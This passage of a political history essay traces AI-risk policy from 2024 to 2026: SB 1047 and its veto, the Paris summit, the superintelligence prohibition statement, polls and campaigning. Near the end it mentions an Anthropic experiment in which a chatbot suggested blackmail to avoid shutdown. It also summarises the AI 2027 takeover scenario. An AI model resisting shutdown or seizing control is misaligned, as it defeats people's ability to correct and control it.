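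Two months later, on 16 April, four American senators proposed something closer to a law. Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, wrote the plan with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, and they sent it to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. They wanted a federal agency or coordinating body to oversee the hardware, development and release of the largest models. Developers would have to guard against their models helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", but the plan covered only dangers from foreign enemies, terrorists or other people misusing AI.

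MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously. It also asked them to add a problem the framework had left out, the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. In December 2024 Romney and his colleagues turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It got no vote, and Romney retired from the Senate weeks later.

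### Trump calls AI dangerous

Donald Trump, then running for a second term, used stronger language than the senators. In February 2024, when the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo asked him about digital currencies, he volunteered that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", according to The Hill's *Trump*. He added that something had to be done "fast", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024). His example was a faked video of him endorsing a product.

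In June 2024 Donald Trump told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI's abilities were "alarming" and described how a fake video might start a nuclear war. In his example, a foreign leader sees a video of the American president announcing that missiles are on their way, believes it, and fires first. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk whether the leader could tell that the video was false, and Musk had replied "there is no way". Trump also mentioned people who say AI will take over the human race, without saying whether he agreed.

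Trump feared that a convincing deepfake could frighten someone into starting a nuclear war, which would not require superintelligence. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* reported that he was also excited by AI. In the same conversation, he called it a "superpower" and said "we have to take the lead over China". He had learned about the technology from "super geniuses" in San Francisco who, he said, gave his campaign $12 million.

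### What SB 1047 would have required

California made the most serious attempt to turn the warnings into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 22-word extinction statement the previous year, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Biden had set the same computing threshold in his executive order, but he had mainly asked companies to report their safety tests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to protect such a model against theft before training began, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable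 risk" of "critical harm". From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

The bill set the threshold for critical harm well below extinction. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last clause came closest to the fear of losing control of AI, though a prosecutor would not have had to prove that the model had any intent.

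Obama had joked in 2016 about keeping someone near the power cord. Wiener's bill would have made this a legal duty by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they still controlled. Companies such as Meta publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The limit was a reasonable concession, because a duty covering downloaded copies would in effect have banned such releases, but it left out the copies that would be hardest to shut down.

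Wiener also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and dropped a new enforcement division, partly to win over lawmakers and the governor. The AI company Anthropic had asked for changes and eventually judged the bill good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that such rules belonged to the federal government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, and critics who thought signing had committed him to little could now point to OpenAI's opposition to the bill.

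### Musk for the bill, Pelosi against it

Musk backed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly's vote. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote, but California should "probably" pass it. Fortune (2024) noted that he cited the "risk to the public", but he did not explain how AI might kill anyone. He argued, as he had to the governors in 2017, that governments already regulate any product that could endanger the public. He also said he had favoured regulating AI for over twenty years, though his well-known public warnings went back only ten.

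Musk's support for the bill is harder to explain as self-interest than his signature on the pause letter, because his own company, xAI, was building models that could cross the bill's threshold. But the same rules would also have bound his larger rivals, including OpenAI. Wiener welcomed Musk's support, saying that neither man was a fan of the other but that they had "common ground" on AI safety, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

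Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, had come out against the bill ten days before Musk's post. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported, "more harmful than helpful" to the aim of leading in AI while protecting consumers. She relied on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who had written that the bill would hurt smaller developers. The $100 million threshold meant the bill didn't apply directly to small companies, but Li worried that large companies, fearing lawsuits, might stop sharing the models that small ones build on.

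Fortune (2024) mentioned that Pelosi may have opposed the bill because Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and might one day run against her daughter for it. Pelosi denied that this had anything to do with her position. There is little need for this explanation, since eight other Democratic members of Congress from California, who had no such family interest, also asked for a veto.

Neither Pelosi nor the House Science Committee Democrats claimed that the danger was imaginary. The committee Democrats told the Assembly's speaker that AI safety was "an unsolved technical challenge" and that there was no "evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law. They argued that tests and standards were too immature for a company to know whether it had complied. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls might well stop a terrorist who gets a recipe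 for a virus from a chatbot, since he would still need a laboratory, but they would do nothing about a cyberattack or a model acting by itself. Their point about immature tests also counts against their position, because nobody can assure the public that a model is safe without a way to measure it.

Other opponents did deny that AI was an existential threat, including a group of organisations that called the harms theoretical in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

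### Hollywood writes to the governor

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. He told a reporter that his decision on a bill like this one could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

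In an open letter on 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) named Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signatories. Ramy Youssef, who had signed the extinction statement, also signed the letter, as did the leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had gone on strike for 118 days in 2023, in large part over studios' use of AI.

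A week earlier, Newsom had signed two bills to protect performers from AI that copies their faces and voices. The signatories thanked him for those and wrote that this bill "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill unrelated to its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

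The entertainers wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction". To support this, they quoted more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies, who thought the most powerful models might soon give people "expanded access to biological weapons" and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill addressed the same harms. The actors did not claim to understand the technology or base their case on superintelligence, which made their letter more modest than the 2023 statement and harder to mock.

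Some supporters of SB 1047, unlike Geoffrey Hinton, thought the more dramatic fears about AI were nonsense. The comedian Adam Conover, who campaigned for the bill, said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the industry's billionaires were causing real risks.

In the rest of the letter, the signatories reminded Newsom, "We voted for you," and asked him to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". Several of them had defended him when opponents tried to remove him from office in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. An anonymous person in touch with the group told The Verge that some of them already suspected Newsom had signed the bills about digital copies so that they would not notice a veto of this one.

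### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom had hinted at his answer a week before the letter, in an interview with the software billionaire Marc Benioff. He said he felt responsible for addressing "some of those more extreme concerns", but asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and added, "I can't solve for everything." He also wanted California to keep its lead in the industry.

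Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face strict standards while a smaller one making critical decisions about people would escape them. He wanted rules that were based on evidence of how AI's abilities were developing and did not hold back innovation unnecessarily.

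The objection about size looked stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its base model at under $6 million. That excludes earlier experiments and the cost of the chips, but it is far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Even so, the objection was an odd reason for a veto, which left models of every size without these rules. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature can widen the law, and the bill already let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027.

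Newsom was right that, for many harms, regulation should depend on how a model is used. An algorithm that decides who gets medical care deserves more scrutiny than one that writes birthday cards. But a model that can help someone design a virus can do so wherever it is installed, so rules for hospitals and banks would not cover the cases the bill was meant to address.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt replied in *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*. They accused him of "doublespeak", quoted the 22-word statement and told readers to "follow the money" to the technology companies' lobbyists. They also wrote that Newsom had denied the harms had any basis in "science and fact". That was unfair, since he had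 used the phrase to praise other people's work on managing AI's risks. They had a stronger case when they said he had delayed action after agreeing that California should not wait.

On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited outside experts to advise him on what to do instead. They included Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom the Office of the Governor of California (2024) quoted on the need "to get the balance right". In their final report, in June 2025, the experts found that evidence about models' contribution to weapons risks and "loss of control concerns has grown", even since their draft that March. Wiener's office later quoted this passage. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be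 able to shut down their models or to undergo annual audits.

### Paris drops the word "safety"

By then national governments had changed their tone. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered his officials to write a plan for America's "global AI dominance".

The next big international meeting opened in Paris on 10 February. Britain had called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, but President Emmanuel Macron of France called his the AI Action Summit. Its agenda covered jobs, culture, innovation, AI in the public interest, and trust, a theme that included safety. Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Some earlier safety work continued in the background. Sixteen companies had said they would write frameworks for handling severe risks by the time of the summit,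 as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes, and several published theirs in the days before it.

The American vice president, JD Vance, told the assembled leaders on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned Europeans that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

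Vance argued that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics of the extinction statement, mostly on the left, had raised the same suspicion in 2023. It is a good reason to read a company's proposals carefully, but it does not apply to SB 1047, which most of the large companies had fought, or to Hinton. Near the end of his speech, Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but said that "focus matters".

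About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

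On 14 February Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich, where leaders were meeting to discuss defence, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the government also said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. The change was therefore a greater defeat for Kamala Harris's broad idea of safety than for the people who feared extinction. In June Trump's administration also dropped the word "safety" when it turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

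### Vance reads a scenario about the end of humanity

Three months after his Paris speech, Vance sounded much less certain in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, published on 21 May 2025. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. *AI 2027* describes an American company that uses AI to speed up its own research until it has a superintelligence, while China races to catch up. The machines kill almost everyone in one ending, after the Americans refuse to slow down, but in the other the Americans pause long enough to regain control.

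Vance doubted that AI would put huge numbers of people out of work. He worried more about teenagers who confide in chatbots, and about what technology had already done to dating and friendship. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, but that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to China's AI.

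Vance also thought his own government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, but the Catholic Church was, and he hoped the new pope would take up the task. Vance, a Catholic convert, seems to have meant this sincerely, but it is a strange way to divide the work. A pope can tell people how to live with powerful machines or urge governments to restrain them, but he can't inspect a data centre or order a company to stop training a model.

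### Changed beliefs or changed priorities?

Much of the change between the Bletchley and Paris summits came from a change of people, though it looks like a loss of belief in the danger. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Biden and Harris left in January 2025. Most of the politicians involved did not state their views on extinction both before and after this period, so we cannot show that they changed their minds.

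At a Senate hearing in July 2024, Vance, then a senator, had already said that technology executives talked up safety dangers to win rules that would protect them from competitors. Trump had called AI dangerous because of faked videos but never said he expected it to end humanity, so he was not abandoning that view when he revoked Biden's order. In May 2025 he signed a law against publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, which addressed one use of the technology that had frightened him.

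Britain's Labour Party is the clearest example of changed priorities. It won the 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies making the most powerful models. By the Paris summit, it had published a plan to attract AI investment to Britain but had not introduced a bill to carry out the promise. Its ministers did not announce that the danger had shrunk, but they faced a weak economy and an American administration that disliked such rules.

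Public statements can't establish what any of these people privately believed. A leader who thinks extinction is a fantasy may give the same speech in Paris as one who thinks it is possible but fears China more. Vance's interview with Douthat helps distinguish the two positions, because he didn't dismiss *AI 2027* as absurd but gave a reason why America might be unable to stop even if the danger were real. That reason would be much weaker if America and China could each check that the other had stopped. Vance didn't propose any such checks, though Obama had spoken in 2016 of working them out.

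## 2025 to spring 2026: left and right join in calls for a prohibition

In May 2025 JD Vance doubted that America could safely pause AI. Weeks later Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now host of the podcast *War Room*, told his listeners that "the most irresponsible people" were building AI for money, for power and in the hope of eternal life. "It must be stopped," he said, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025).

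Other Republicans were also turning against the technology companies. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed that provision, as did Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had already voted for the bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Republicans' opposition had little to do with extinction, but people looking for allies against the AI companies could now see some on the right.

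Daron Acemoglu, an economist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, told Salon that the more people talked about superintelligence, the more of "a boost these companies get" in raising money and winning attention. Four months later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since a ban would help the companies less than a warning would.

### Thirty words and two conditions

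That call was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in".

The pause the institute wanted in 2023 would have ended after six months unless extended. A prohibition would continue until developers had persuaded both scientists and the public, so the burden of proof would fall on the companies. The prohibition was also narrower than the pause, which would have covered any model more powerful than GPT-4. It would let companies keep improving their products as long as they did not build superintelligence.

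Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but he was right that the prohibition need not be permanent.

In a preamble, the organisers said AI tools might bring great health and prosperity. They then listed concerns about superintelligence, ranging from "human economic obsolescence" and losses of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". Extinction, which came last, had been the only harm in the 22-word statement of 2023. People could sign the new statement because of any concern on the list.

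More than 1,300 people had signed the statement when Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported its launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures within days. By July 2026 there were 71,390, more than twice as many as on the pause letter, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That is still a small number for a worldwide petition, and the names at the top of the list attracted far more attention than the total.

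### Prince Harry and Steve Bannon on one list

Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed, and so did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The businessman Richard Branson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the musician will.i.am, the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed.

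Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said such arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" until then. That was an exaggeration, since Wozniak had signed the pause letter, Grimes had already signed the 22-word statement, and Gordon-Levitt had campaigned for California's bill. The support from the American right was new. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 22-word statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

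The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this time, although Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed the 22-word statement. Musk, the best-known name on the pause letter, did not sign either. Tegmark told O'Brien he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to agree, because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in.

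The signatories gave very different reasons. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, includes comments from eleven of them besides the institute's own leaders. Only two, Russell and the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, used the word "extinction". Beall wrote that when researchers warn of extinction and "tech leaders build doomsday bunkers, prudence demands we listen".

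Fry feared "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Robinson wrote about dignity and justice. Prince Harry wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it" and added, "There is no second chance." He could have meant extinction, lost jobs or something less tangible.

Gordon-Levitt objected to products that people already use. He asked whether AI needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising, and said this was what the companies meant by superintelligence. But a company could do all of those things with a chatbot far less capable than any human expert, and the prohibition would not stop it.

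### What the pollsters asked

The institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette, an American consultancy, surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Few people have a settled opinion about superintelligence, so the pollsters first described "superhuman AI" to respondents. They said it would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could improve itself and outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war. They added that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

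They then asked whether and how it should be developed. Thirty per cent said never, and about 34% said only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe, which together make up the 64% in the institute's headline. Another 16% wanted development to continue through normal business or as quickly as possible.

Tegmark used a more dramatic figure, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and Tegmark subtracted them from 100%. His 95% includes people who were unsure and about 11% who were happy to leave the matter to normal business, so the 64% is the fairer number.

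Even that figure depends on a description that most respondents had probably just read for the first time. Other answers were less reliable because respondents could agree with several policies at once. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Two-thirds of respondents called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and almost identical shares said the same about AI that nobody could control, AI that replaced human decision-making, and power concentrated in AI's makers. Answers varied more with how much people knew about AI. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% thought extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest.

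### Sanders starts with jobs, Bannon with God

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont who ran twice for the Democratic presidential nomination, came to the subject through the issue of jobs. In late 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee estimated that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He also held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton.

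In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders then listed the questions he wanted Congress to answer. He began with the billionaires who control AI and went on to jobs, democracy, teenagers who befriend chatbots, electricity and robot soldiers. He asked only at the end whether people might lose control of the planet, and he illustrated the danger with HAL, the computer Musk had mentioned in 2014.

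In December 2025, Bernie Sanders told CNN that the "science fiction fear of AI running the world" was less outrageous than people had thought, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world*. He called for a pause in AI development, but Bowden's headline for *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* also included his question about what people would do without jobs.

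Sanders discussed the danger at greater length in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, which the Congressional Record printed in full. Early in the speech, he warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". He admitted that he had failed physics in college and was repeating what Hinton and other experts had told him. Some of his reasoning was weak. Demis Hassabis had said the AI revolution would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, so Sanders multiplied the two figures and concluded that its impact would be a hundred times as great.

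Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban new AI data centres "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Such a ban would be simpler to enforce than a ban on a kind of intelligence, because inspectors can easily find a data centre. It would also help with electricity bills and water use, two of his other complaints. But companies could keep training more capable models in existing data centres, and the ban would also block buildings meant for harmless services. He did not propose prohibiting superintelligence itself until September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

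In an interview after a conservative conference in December 2025, Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time". "We are summoning the demon," he said in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). Musk had used the same words in 2014 to draw a comparison with horror stories, but Bannon meant them religiously. He said the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and "now this is man doing it". He also made a political complaint much like Sanders's, asking whether "the tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal".

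His interviewer, Jon Stokes, who helps run an AI company, does not believe in superintelligence. He compared talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire to scare each other. But he still expected the religious argument to be powerful in politics, especially combined with voters' worries about jobs and electricity.

In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require tests and government approval for the most powerful models before release. They cited biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They asked for much less than the prohibition Bannon had endorsed in October. A company could still build a superintelligence and then apply for permission to release it, and a system its makers cannot control may be dangerous before they apply.

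Bannon and Sanders both thought billionaires had too much power over AI, but they proposed different remedies. Sanders wanted voters to decide how everyone could share AI's benefits, and he rejected the race with China. The letter Bannon signed appealed to "American strength" and praised Trump's leadership.

### British politicians sign a milder text

The British campaign group ControlAI tried to persuade politicians one at a time. In December 2024 it had about three staff for the work and no existing contacts, and it began asking MPs and members of the House of Lords for meetings. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

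These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declared the conflict of interest and concluded that ControlAI deserved more money. They reported that about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse.

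The signatories ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of these politicians had committed to less than the American signatories had. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a politician could sign it without endorsing that view. The politicians did assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they asked the government to keep Labour's election promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

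Some signatories then proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require ministers to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

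### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The Verge described the meeting in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, excerpted the article.

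The guests ratified a text that coalition members had written at several workshops, and the institute published it on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisations that backed it included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Branson signed again, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader joined them.

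The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and one of the principles is the prohibition of superintelligence. The word "extinction" does not appear, but several other principles address the fears behind the word. Powerful systems must have an off switch, and nobody may design AI to copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Another principle forbids AI that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is close to the broad definition of existential risk.

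Most of the rest concerns harms that do not require superintelligence. The signatories wanted developers to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, as drug makers test medicines. They opposed AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies. They also wanted criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

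Work gets less attention than a union might want, and the promises about shared prosperity and democratic consent are general. The AFL-CIO's institute therefore published a supplement in which it called work "an essential element of human dignity", asked for stronger bargaining rights, and warned against accepting the spread of AI as inevitable.

In 2023 Timnit Gebru and others had accused the institute of neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. The declaration's broad agenda addressed that criticism, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, signed a text that included a ban on superintelligence. The breadth also made the demand less distinct. A politician can support the declaration because of its rules for children and never mention the ban.

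The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* also states that signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, later signed it, although in November 2025 he had announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". By then 313 organisations had endorsed the declaration. That number is less impressive than it looks, because the list published in April includes a Norwegian secondary school and a river club, and lists several names twice.

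The Future of Life Institute published a second poll, *New Poll* (2026), with the declaration. In February, pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with the declaration's principles. Sixty-nine per cent supported the prohibition and 9% opposed it. That was the lowest support for any principle whose results the institute published; 83% wanted an off switch and 77% wanted criminal penalties for executives.

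### Paying for an audience

Campaigners now wanted to reach people who never read open letters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that they were paying online video makers to talk about AI. About a dozen creators, including one who had made videos about romance novels, had just finished an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

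ControlAI worked with YouTube creators because they reached far more people than its own channel did. The channel's videos together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science series *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on more. It had also started an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million in five American states, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*.

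David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. On this view, wealthy donors had manufactured the concern that campaigners then cited as public demand. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told the newspaper that he worked with creators because he saw a "massive awareness gap with the public" and people get much of their information from creators. That explains why a group would pay creators, but it doesn't show that their viewers are learning something true, since people may be unaware of a danger because it isn't real.

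Hank Green, who presented the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he had also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. Both sides can cite his case, since ControlAI did not require him to share its belief, but 1.8 million people watched a warning that he largely doubted.

The critics' best example is a video by Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then found another detail in the company's paper, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and reached 10 million views. Creators whose income depends on views have a strong incentive to choose the most frightening accurate description, and may eventually choose an inaccurate one.

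Still, money cannot explain most of the public's unease. In a Pew survey that Salon reported in June 2025, 58% of Americans worried that the government would not regulate AI enough, while 21% worried that it would go too far. The Seismic Foundation, which sides with the campaigners, found that the public ranked existential risk below lost jobs and damage to relationships. The industry was also buying influence, through political funds backed by Meta and OpenAI.

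Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the declaration, said the money on both sides had polarised policymakers just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

### How would a prohibition work?

Neither of the statement's conditions has an obvious test. The signatories did not say how many scientists make a broad consensus, which fields they should come from, or who would count them. They did not say whether strong public buy-in would be measured by a vote or a poll, and the institute's own polls show how much an answer can depend on the question. Nor did they say which countries' publics count, although a superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth.

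The statement's wording is also a difficulty because it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which depends on who builds it and how rushed they are. In the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the coalition changed this to "can be done", which engineers could assess more easily. But a method that is safe in principle can still fail if a careless company uses it.

The vague conditions for lifting the ban matter little for now, since nobody claims that either has been met. The ban's scope is a more urgent question. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they might reach superintelligence through many small improvements. Mowshowitz took the signatories to mean that nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He argued that they could state their opposition without proposing a specific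 policy. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need a specific limit, like the computing threshold in California's failed bill, and companies would have a strong incentive to stay just below it.

People also disagree about how much humanity would lose under a prohibition. Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools could bring AI's benefits, and Fry saw "simply no need" for it. If they are right, humanity gives up little by waiting. But 58% of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. If only a superintelligence could do that, many people would die during the delay. Harari and Fry gave no evidence in their notes for their claim that tools would be enough.

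Rivalry between states is the hardest problem for a prohibition. According to Axios, the prevailing White House view was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Sanders answered that nobody should race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet". His argument persuades people who believe that no country could control a superintelligence. But a government that expects to control its own will still see it as a prize, as Putin saw AI in 2017, and will fear that a rival may build one first.

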